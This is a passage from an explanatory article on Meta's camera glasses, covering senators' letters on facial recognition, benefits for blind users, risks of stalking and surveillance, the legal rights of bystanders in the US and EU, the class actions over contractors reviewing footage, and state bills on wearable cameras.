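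If Meta does go ahead, it may well start with blind users, since both the memo and Bosworth mention them.

### The March letter

Markey, Wyden and Merkley wrote to Zuckerberg on 17 March, about a month after the Times story, and asked for written answers by 6 April. Senator Markey's office (2026) published the letter in full. The senators ask how long Meta would keep biometric data, whether wearers and bystanders could have it deleted, and whether Meta uses it to train AI models. They also ask about privacy assessments, outside audits, error rates for different groups, and sharing data with police or the Department of Homeland Security, which runs immigration enforcement.

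The senators ask whether wearers could upload pictures of people they know, whether Meta would match faces to Facebook and Instagram profiles, and whether it would keep the face templates in a central database. They also ask whether Facebook and Instagram users could opt out of matching. An opt-out would protect only people who knew about the feature and found the setting, so the default would matter a good deal.

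The hardest question is how Meta would get "affirmative express consent" from everyone whose biometric data the glasses capture. To find out whether a passer-by has agreed, the glasses would have to scan their face, which itself requires consent. Taken strictly, the senators' standard would rule out facial recognition on any busy street. Meta could come closer to meeting it by storing names only for people who had agreed and immediately discarding anyone else's face template. The code in the app worked differently, if Constantin's account of the unrecognised faces is right.

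The senators warn that the glasses might reveal personal information even about people who have made their profiles private. That goes further than the Times story behind the warning, in which the options were to identify people connected to the wearer or people with public accounts. A private profile could still appear under the first option, but only to a wearer already connected to its owner.

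In January 2025, Meta relaxed the privacy reviews that its FTC settlement requires and limited how long they could take, according to the Times story in the Oman Observer. Andie Millan, a director of risk review in the division that makes the glasses, told staff that the changes would "push the bounds" of the settlement. She added, "Mark wants to push on it a little bit." Meta could therefore truthfully answer the senators' question about privacy assessments by saying that it had reviewed the feature, but they would still need to know how thorough the review was.

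No reply from Meta to the March letter appears to be public. The analyses of the app partly answered the senators' questions by showing that the version Meta had built kept its database on the phone, but they did not establish where the names and templates in that database would have come from.

Wyden and Markey wrote to Meta again in October, this time without Merkley, and their concern had shifted from a planned feature to things that had already happened. The passages Cole quotes are about intimate imagery, human review and AI training. The letter also repeats the March request that Meta explain whether people can have their biometric data deleted. The focus on past events makes the letter harder to dismiss, because Meta's contractors have already labelled the pictures and it can no longer reply that it has decided nothing, as it could about a future product.

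### What blind wearers would gain

A blind woman who walks into a staff room may not know who is there until somebody speaks. A colleague who smiles and waves at her gets no response and may think her rude. Glasses that quietly told her Maria was by the window would give her information that everyone else in the room gets at a glance, and nobody thinks a sighted person needs Maria's consent to recognise her.

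Mike Buckley, the chief executive of Be My Eyes, which makes technology for blind people, told the Times he had talked with Meta for a year about such glasses. He called the idea "so important and powerful for this group of humans". His company works with Meta, so he is not neutral. But Mark Riccobono, the president of the National Federation of the Blind, also said he would support offering the glasses at the group's conference, though he knew of no specific plan to do so.

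Their case is strong, but it mainly supports recognising a small set of faces. The woman in the staff room needs to recognise colleagues, friends and relatives, most of whom would probably agree if she asked. She has much less need to identify strangers on the bus. By limiting recognition to a small set, Meta could provide most of the benefit without searching public Instagram accounts or checking which customers are blind.

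### Stalking and surveillance

The danger grows with the number of strangers the glasses can identify. A woman who does not want to talk to a pickup artist can now refuse to give her name, or give a false one. Neither would protect her if his glasses could match her face to her account. He could also learn her name without speaking to her, so she might not recognize him if he later turned up at her workplace.

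The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in Washington wrote to the FTC on the day of the Times story, asking it to investigate and keep the feature off the market (EPIC, 2026). The letter gave examples of people who could suffer, including patients blackmailed after being identified at a clinic and worshippers tracked to their place of worship. EPIC also wrote to the privacy regulators of nine states, including California, according to its *Senators Demand Answers on Meta’s Plans for Facial Recognition ‘Smart’ Glasses* (2026).

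EPIC argues that limiting the names a wearer sees would not be enough, because Meta itself could use the glasses to track people. Meta would learn little about who was where if the matching stayed on the phone and Meta received neither the face templates nor the results. The app's code seems to have compared faces on the phone, which is somewhat reassuring, but Meta could change that in an update, and bystanders would have no way to tell.

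EPIC's legal argument is less certain. EPIC says that releasing the feature would inevitably break an FTC order against misrepresenting how well Meta protects personal information. A company can avoid misrepresentation by being frank about an intrusive product, so "inevitably" seems too strong. EPIC also cites the law on children's data and the general ban on unfair business practices. State laws on biometric data may matter more.

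The Consumer Federation of America joined the campaign by organising a letter to Meta, EssilorLuxottica, the White House and several regulators, according to EPIC. More than 70 organisations warned Meta of the risks to immigrants, protesters, abuse victims and others. By 21 May the attorney general of Texas had opened an investigation into the glasses, according to the title of EPIC's *Texas AG opens investigation into Meta glasses over privacy, biometric concerns* (2026).

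The three senators were especially worried about protests. They wrote in March that federal agencies were already using facial recognition to identify people at lawful demonstrations, and that putting it in consumer glasses would make such surveillance seem normal. People may stay away from protests if they think strangers could identify them, even if no one ever does.

Immigration agents have already worn Meta's glasses on duty. According to Biometric Update's *Senators press Meta on facial recognition plans for smart glasses*, people have reported seeing them on agents in six states, and some of the agents were photographing or recording members of the public. Border Patrol agents also appeared to use a pair to film protesters in Evanston, Illinois, during an operation in December 2025. None of this reporting shows that the agents used facial recognition on the glasses.

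Customs and Border Protection, which includes the Border Patrol, said it had no arrangement with Meta and did not authorise personal recording devices, though officers may wear their own sunglasses. If the agents were using their own glasses, their recordings may fall outside the rules on keeping and disclosing body camera footage. An agency could still run a picture from the glasses through a separate facial recognition system later, as it could with a phone picture. Facial recognition built into the glasses would let an agent learn a protester's name on the spot, and would also let protesters identify any agent whose face was uncovered.

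## What rights does a person recorded by someone else's glasses have?

In the United States, a person filmed in public by a stranger usually has no legal right to stop the filming or have the recording deleted. Her rights are stronger if the wearer secretly recorded a private conversation or posted a naked picture of her. Some states also restrict face scans. She has fewer legal options against Meta than against the wearer, partly because the main legal complaint about the glasses is that Meta misled its customers, and she is not a customer.

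The law treats a wearer recording someone, the wearer posting the recording, and Meta storing it or using it for training as separate acts. A wearer can break the law by recording a conversation even if he never posts it, and Meta can unlawfully use a photo that the wearer took legally.

### Filming people in public

American courts usually ask whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy, meaning one that most people would accept as justified in that place. A person has one in a changing room but generally not while crossing a street. In most states, a victim can sue for "intrusion upon seclusion" if someone pries into her private affairs in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. According to the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American law that many courts follow, photographing a person on a public street creates no liability.

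Several federal appeals courts have held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects filming police officers at work in public. A state law banning all filming of strangers would therefore probably fail in court, and it would also stop a protester from filming an immigration agent.

The woman on the phone in the Chicago café, who was in the background when a wearer photographed his friend, almost certainly has no claim against him for taking the photo. The café's owner could ban cameras and ask him to leave, but the woman could not require the owner to do so.

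### Recording conversations

The law protects conversations more than pictures. The federal Wiretap Act lets people record a conversation they take part in, unless they do so to commit a crime or another legal wrong. About a dozen states require everyone's consent, at least when the conversation is private.

California is one of them, but its law covers only "confidential" conversations, not those the speakers could reasonably expect others to overhear or record. CalMatters' *SB 1130* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first offence at $2,500, and jail is also possible. The victim can also sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their losses, whichever is more.

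In the café, the wearer's microphone picked up part of the woman's call while he asked about a cake. He was not part of her call, so his consent does not make the recording legal. Illinois also bans secretly recording other people's private conversations. But if people at the next table could hear her, a court would probably decide the call was not private. It might also doubt that he meant to record her.

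Oregon, Wyden's home state, is stricter. With some exceptions, anyone recording a face-to-face conversation there must specifically tell everyone in it, even in a public place. A federal appeals court upheld the law in January 2025. A pickup artist in Portland who records video and sound of a woman without telling her is probably committing a crime, and a small light on his glasses may not count as telling her.

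The massage parlour workers whom men filmed for Instagram have a better case than the woman in the café, because a worker alone with a customer behind a closed door can reasonably expect that nobody else is listening. In California, Illinois and other states that require everyone's consent, she could probably sue the man who filmed her, and a prosecutor could charge him. In Texas or New York, the man's own consent is normally enough to make the sound recording legal.

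The massage worker might still sue the customer for intrusion. In *Sanders v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999), a television reporter took a job at a telephone psychic company and filmed her colleagues with a camera hidden in her hat. California's Supreme Court held that an employee could sue even though co-workers could overhear him. The ruling binds only California's courts, but its reasoning fits the massage room well, because agreeing to be seen by one customer does not mean agreeing to be seen by millions of people.

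The practical obstacles may be greater. She would have to find out who filmed her, pay a lawyer or find one who will work for a share of the damages, and perhaps put her name in a public court file. If the video shows her discussing sex for money, she may fear that suing will lead the police to investigate her instead of the man who filmed her.

### Nudity and voyeurism

The federal voyeurism law of 2004 makes it a crime to deliberately capture an image of someone's "private area" without their consent where they have a reasonable expectation of privacy. A private area is the genitals, pubic area, buttocks or female breast, naked or in underwear. The law applies only in places under special federal jurisdiction, such as military bases and some other federal property, so it would not cover an ordinary gym or massage parlour.

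State laws cover most such places, though their wording varies. They typically ban secretly filming people who are undressing or using a bathroom, and many also ban filming under clothing. Most apply only if the person filming acted on purpose. They protect someone deliberately filmed in a changing room, but not a wife who undresses in front of glasses that her husband left recording on a bedside table by mistake.

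None of these laws does much for the women in the pickup videos, who are fully dressed. They also do little for the massage worker unless the camera records her or a colleague undressing.

### Posting the video

A wearer who can legally record a stranger can usually post the recording too. Appearing in the recording does not give the stranger the copyright, which normally belongs to whoever made it. The stranger could sue if the wearer revealed private facts about her that are of no legitimate public concern, but a court might not consider her face or workplace private.

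A person recorded by someone else's glasses may have a stronger legal claim if the wearer makes money from the video. Many states let people sue when someone uses their likeness in advertising without permission. A pickup artist who promotes a paid course with a clip of a woman he recorded could be liable under such a law, although he might argue that the clip is commentary or entertainment.

Congress has gone further on intimate images. The Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes. The penalty is up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult. Since 19 May 2026, social media platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The FTC enforces the removal rule.

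The Act covers only nudity and sexual activity, so it gives the woman in an ordinary pickup video no right to have Instagram remove it, even if the video brings her abuse. She also can't easily sue Instagram, because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Her best legal option is to sue the man who filmed her, but her quickest remedy is to report the video under Instagram's own rules.

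A separate law that took effect in 2022 lets a person sue in federal court for $150,000 if someone discloses an intimate image of her while knowing that she has not agreed, or recklessly ignoring whether she has. "Disclose" includes making an image accessible to others, so the woman in the bedroom could argue that Meta disclosed her image when it gave the clip to contractors in Nairobi. Meta would probably reply that it did not know what the clip showed. That defense would be harder to make for any clips it sent after the newspapers published the workers' accounts. Her argument appears to be untested against an AI company.

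### What can a bystander demand from Meta?

The woman in the café might care more about the picture and sound that went to Meta than about the wearer's photo. No general federal privacy law lets her request them. About twenty states have passed consumer privacy laws, and California's is the best known. A state analysis of a recent bill, the California Legislature's *SB 1130*, lists the rights that law gives consumers, including notice, access and deletion.

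These laws regulate companies above a certain size, so they do not apply to the wearer. Until this year, California's right to delete covered only information that a company had collected from the consumer, so Meta could say that the right did not cover the woman's picture because it came from the wearer. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, a newly signed law, SB 923, extends the right to information collected about her. The company may keep the minimum record needed to make sure the information stays deleted.

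That would give a Californian bystander a clear right to ask. Meta could still refuse if it had no reasonable way to tell which pictures show her, and deleting them would not undo any training already done with them. She can complain to the state's privacy agency or its attorney general, but the law allows private lawsuits only over certain data breaches. The woman in the café is in Illinois, which has no comparable general law, so she would have to rely on Meta to agree voluntarily.

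The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices on behalf of people who cannot sue. A practice is deceptive if a company misleads reasonable customers about something that matters to them, such as who will see their videos. That fits the wearers' complaint better than the bystanders', since the woman in the café may never have seen an advertisement for the glasses. A practice is unfair if it causes a substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. This fits her complaint better, because she could not have avoided a picture she knew nothing about.

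The FTC brought a similar case in 2023, when it accused Ring, Amazon's home camera company, of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and of training algorithms on videos without consent. Ring settled for $5.8 million and had to delete the videos it had reviewed unlawfully, along with the models it had built from them. The FTC can therefore seek the deletion of models trained on recordings, which a person can't achieve by deleting the recordings alone. But Ring's customers had mostly put up the cameras themselves, so a case for bystanders would have to extend this protection to people who didn't set up the device.

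Meta is already under a 20-year FTC order that followed a $5 billion settlement in 2019. If the glasses' advertising misrepresented how far Meta protects people's information, the FTC could use that order to seek penalties for each violation without first winning a new one. No FTC action over the glasses appears to be public. Anyone can send the FTC a complaint, but the agency does not have to pursue it and rarely resolves individual cases.

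### What if the glasses scan a face?

Illinois has the strongest American law on face scans. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. Someone scanned without permission can sue the company for $1,000 if it was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. The law excludes ordinary photographs, so it protects someone recorded by the glasses only if Meta turned their picture into a face template.

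If Meta launches facial recognition, a wearer's glasses could scan the face of a man passing by in Chicago without a release. Two court rulings make this less clearly a violation than it seems.

In 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against Clayton Zellmer, who had no Facebook account but appeared in photos that his friends uploaded. Facebook's software had made a numerical "face signature" from his face to check whether he matched a user. The court accepted evidence that the signature could not identify him, so the Illinois law did not cover it. Meta could make the same argument about a passer-by if the glasses scanned their face, found no match and deleted the scan. The argument would be harder to make if the glasses kept the template so that a wearer could add a name later, as the code in Meta's app seemed to allow.

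The other obstacle is that Meta's app appeared to compare faces on the wearer's phone. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court held that Apple did not collect or possess the fingerprints and face data that customers stored on their own devices. But Apple's customers, unlike the passer-by, had chosen to scan themselves. The Illinois law applies to individuals as well as companies, so the passer-by might also be able to sue the wearer if he could find him.

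LexisNexis' *Privacy Concerns about Smart Glasses Catch Legislators’ Eyes* (2026) reports that the attorney Joseph Lazzarotti compared the glasses to a make-up company's virtual try-on tool. Customers sued the company, Charlotte Tilbury, under the Illinois law in 2022. It settled and denied wrongdoing, so there is no ruling for others to rely on.

A passer-by in Texas could not sue under the state's biometric law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation. In 2024, Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion over Facebook's old face-tagging system. The attorney general was investigating the glasses by May, but the investigation does not appear to have led to a lawsuit or settlement by early December. It would be hard to prove that Meta had captured faces with a feature it never launched.

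Most state consumer privacy laws also require consent before a company uses biometric data to identify someone, but they leave enforcement to officials, so a passer-by cannot sue under them. The state regulators whom EPIC warned about the feature could still act. The FTC's order requires Meta to get users' express consent before it uses facial recognition in ways that go materially beyond what it has told them. Because this requirement covers users, it gives little protection to a passer-by without a Meta account.

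Some families have already sued over the unreleased software. AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* reports that two parents and their children, from Illinois and California, filed a case in September 2026. Two days later, The News International's *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos* (2026) described a proposed class action that accuses Meta of harvesting millions of photos from its networks without consent. The two reports may concern the same case. If the accusation about the photos is true, those affected could include many people who have never been near the glasses.

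### The lawsuits over human review

Clarkson Law Firm filed the main case against Meta on 4 March 2026, within a week of the Swedish newspapers' report on the footage in Nairobi. The case is in the federal court for northern California, on behalf of two buyers, Gina Bartone of New Jersey and Mateo Canu of Los Angeles. MediaLaws' *Designed for Privacy?* says the two buyers want to represent everyone in the United States who bought the Ray-Ban or Oakley models. The defendants are Meta and Luxottica of America, part of the company that makes the glasses.

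The buyers say Meta deceived them. Its advertising called the glasses "designed for privacy, controlled by you", and they claim it did not adequately disclose that contractors might watch their footage. Meta had made similar promises from the start, saying in September 2023 that the glasses were "built with privacy at their core" (Gioino, 2026, *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses*).

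In Clarkson Law Firm's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), which followed on 26 March, the buyers argue that privacy "carries a real premium in the marketplace". By this argument, if people paid more for the glasses because they believed the privacy promise, each of them lost money, and nobody has to prove that a contractor saw a particular buyer's bedroom.

Other buyers sued the same month. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, lists at least seven related cases in the same court, two of which also name Sama, the contractor in Nairobi. In another case, Beltran and others' *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that thousands of workers reviewed and labelled footage sent to Sama, some of it from inside users' homes. By October the litigation had been consolidated.

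Bystanders joined the privacy suit over Meta's AI smart glasses when the lawyers amended the complaint on 31 August, the date given by Hong (2026) in *‘Feeding the beast’*. Dupré (2026), in *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims*, dates the amendment to 1 September, but MLex's *In US privacy suit over Meta AI smart glasses, amended claims filed* (2026) had already reported it on 31 August.

The lawsuit makes the new claim that even a bystander who sees the glasses and agrees to be filmed "cannot have consented to the mass amalgamation of their data". The lawyers say Meta has made no effort to tell bystanders that it stores recordings and that people overseas may look at them. Wyden and Markey made nearly the same argument two months later, but only about intimate imagery. The lawsuit applies it to any bystander, which would include a waiter standing behind a tourist's menu, whom the glasses record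 in AI mode.

### Is the suit by more than 70 people a separate case?

In mid-September several outlets reported that more than 70 people had sued Meta because contractors saw their intimate images. This is probably the amended class action. Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* reports that "dozens of consumers" joined the expanded complaint. The News International's *Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the suit by more than 70 people is also in a northern California federal court. None of these reports states that the cases are the same, so there may be two.

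The News International describes the 70 as people who bought the glasses and people the glasses recorded. MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) describes them all as users. The difference matters legally because users accepted Meta's terms and bystanders did not.

The 230-page complaint accuses Meta of fraud and false advertising. The plaintiffs also want the court to stop Meta from introducing biometric tools on the glasses. Sellers (2026) reports in *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land* that the plaintiffs combine wiretapping claims with claims that the product is defective.

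The defect claim could help bystanders because they don't need to have bought the product to sue. A pedestrian hit by a car because its brakes were faulty can sue the manufacturer, and a bystander could similarly argue that glasses that send her image to strangers are defective. But courts developed this kind of claim for physical injuries and property damage, and may not accept it for a loss of privacy.

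### Meta's defence and the state of the case

"We disagree with these allegations and will fight them," a Meta spokesperson told Hong. The company says many others review data in the same way, and it again points to its filter for identifying information.

Meta would probably argue against wearers that its terms disclosed all this. That argument is reasonably strong against a wearer who asked the glasses about a menu, and weaker against one who didn't realise the camera was on. A judge would also have to decide whether a disclosure in the terms can correct the impression given by a slogan on the box. The defence fails almost completely against bystanders, since they agreed to no terms. Lawyers at Barnes & Thornburg ask "whose privacy is being protected" when a company promises a product designed for privacy.

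A federal court will hear a case only from someone who has suffered a concrete injury, and most bystanders cannot show that Meta ever had a picture of them. A wearer can check her own account and voice log, but a bystander would need Meta's records, which she can demand only once the case has survived Meta's attempts to have it dismissed. To win for millions of bystanders at once, the lawyers must also persuade the judge, Edward Chen, that the bystanders' claims are similar enough to decide together. That may be difficult because some people were in the background of a street scene and others were filmed in bed.

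As of 5 December, there appears to be no public ruling on whether the bystanders' claims can proceed, and no court has found any of the allegations true. The question was still open in October, when lawyers at Barnes & Thornburg discussed it in the Law360 article *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*.

Another proposed class action followed reports that the glasses had recorded conversations without the wake phrase. Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* describes a wearer's claim that his pair recorded several of his conversations this way. Wiretap law generally punishes intentional recording, so Meta may argue that a software fault does not qualify. The wearer could answer that keeping the recordings afterwards was intentional.

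### How Europe differs

The waiter in Portugal would have rights against Meta without being its customer, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects anyone whose personal data a company handles. Meta must have a legal basis for storing the waiter's picture and another for training on it, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that the waiter's interests do not outweigh. To identify the waiter by a face scan, it would normally need explicit consent. The GDPR exempts the tourist while the picture serves purely personal purposes, but probably not after the tourist posts it for anyone to see. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a transport company whose ticket inspectors wore body cameras had to inform the people they filmed at the time of recording. The ruling may not apply to Meta's glasses, because the inspectors worked for the company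 and the tourist does not work for Meta, but it makes recording people without telling them harder to defend.

The waiter can ask Meta for a copy of the picture or for its deletion, complain to a regulator for free, and sue for compensation. In practice, Meta may answer that it can't tell which pictures show the waiter, and the GDPR doesn't require a company to collect more data just to identify someone. The main advantage over American law is that a regulator can investigate even if the waiter never discovers the picture. It can fine Meta up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, and the EU's privacy regulators said in 2024 that they could in some cases order a company to delete an AI model trained on unlawfully processed data. None appears to have ordered this over the glasses.

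### Bills on camera glasses

California came closest to a general law on camera glasses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1130, on 30 September 2026. Democratic state senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, who wrote the bill, wanted wearable cameras to follow "the same consent expectations" that Californians already rely on elsewhere, according to her office. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1130* (2026), new wearable technology has exposed "significant gaps in existing privacy protections".

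GovBuddy's *SB 1130* (2026) reproduces the final text of the bill, which would have made it a crime to use a wearable device to record people without explicit consent in any part of a shop or office where they could reasonably expect privacy. The maximum penalty was a $1,500 fine and a year in jail. The massage room closely fits the bill's description of such a place, and the bill would have covered silent video, which the existing law on conversations does not. It would not have protected a woman filmed on the beach or the street. The massage worker would have needed a prosecutor to take up her case, because the bill gave victims no right to sue.

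The bill would also have banned disabling a recording light. From 2028, it would have barred companies from selling wearable cameras in California without a light, sound or other signal prominent enough to alert a reasonable person nearby. This requirement might have affected Meta more than the new crime would have. The bill counted storing another person's voice or video as recording, but not briefly processing and then discarding it. On recent models, the capture light stays off when a wearer asks a single question, yet Meta may store the audio, including a bystander's voice. Meta might have had to signal those recordings or stop storing them.

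Legislators protected manufacturers from liability for a wearer's secret filming, but did not exempt them from the rule about signals. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, opposed the bill and warned in July that its definition of a wearable recording device was broad enough to include headsets and action cameras (CCIA, 2026). The final version exempted employer-provided headsets and ordinary wireless headphones, but not action cameras.

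The bill passed the Assembly by 57 votes to 14 and the Senate by 29 to 10. Both majorities were above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but California's legislature has not overridden one for more than forty years. It does not appear to have tried to override this one before the session ended on 30 November, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

Louisiana's HB 410 would require a person who records a private face-to-face conversation on a portable device to notify everyone taking part, and would let victims sue for damages and legal fees. That would give the massage worker protection that California's bill did not. The bill has exceptions for public meetings, for preserving evidence and for people recording in their own homes. LexisNexis reports that it had passed the state's House by 22 April 2026, over objections from the Louisiana Press Association that it could hinder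 reporting.

LexisNexis found that at least ten states considered bills on smart glasses in 2026, most of them about schools. Utah enacted one of these, HB 42. No federal bill appears to be aimed specifically at camera glasses. Wyden or Markey could introduce one at any time without a committee's permission, but it would probably need support from the Senate's Republican majority to reach a vote.
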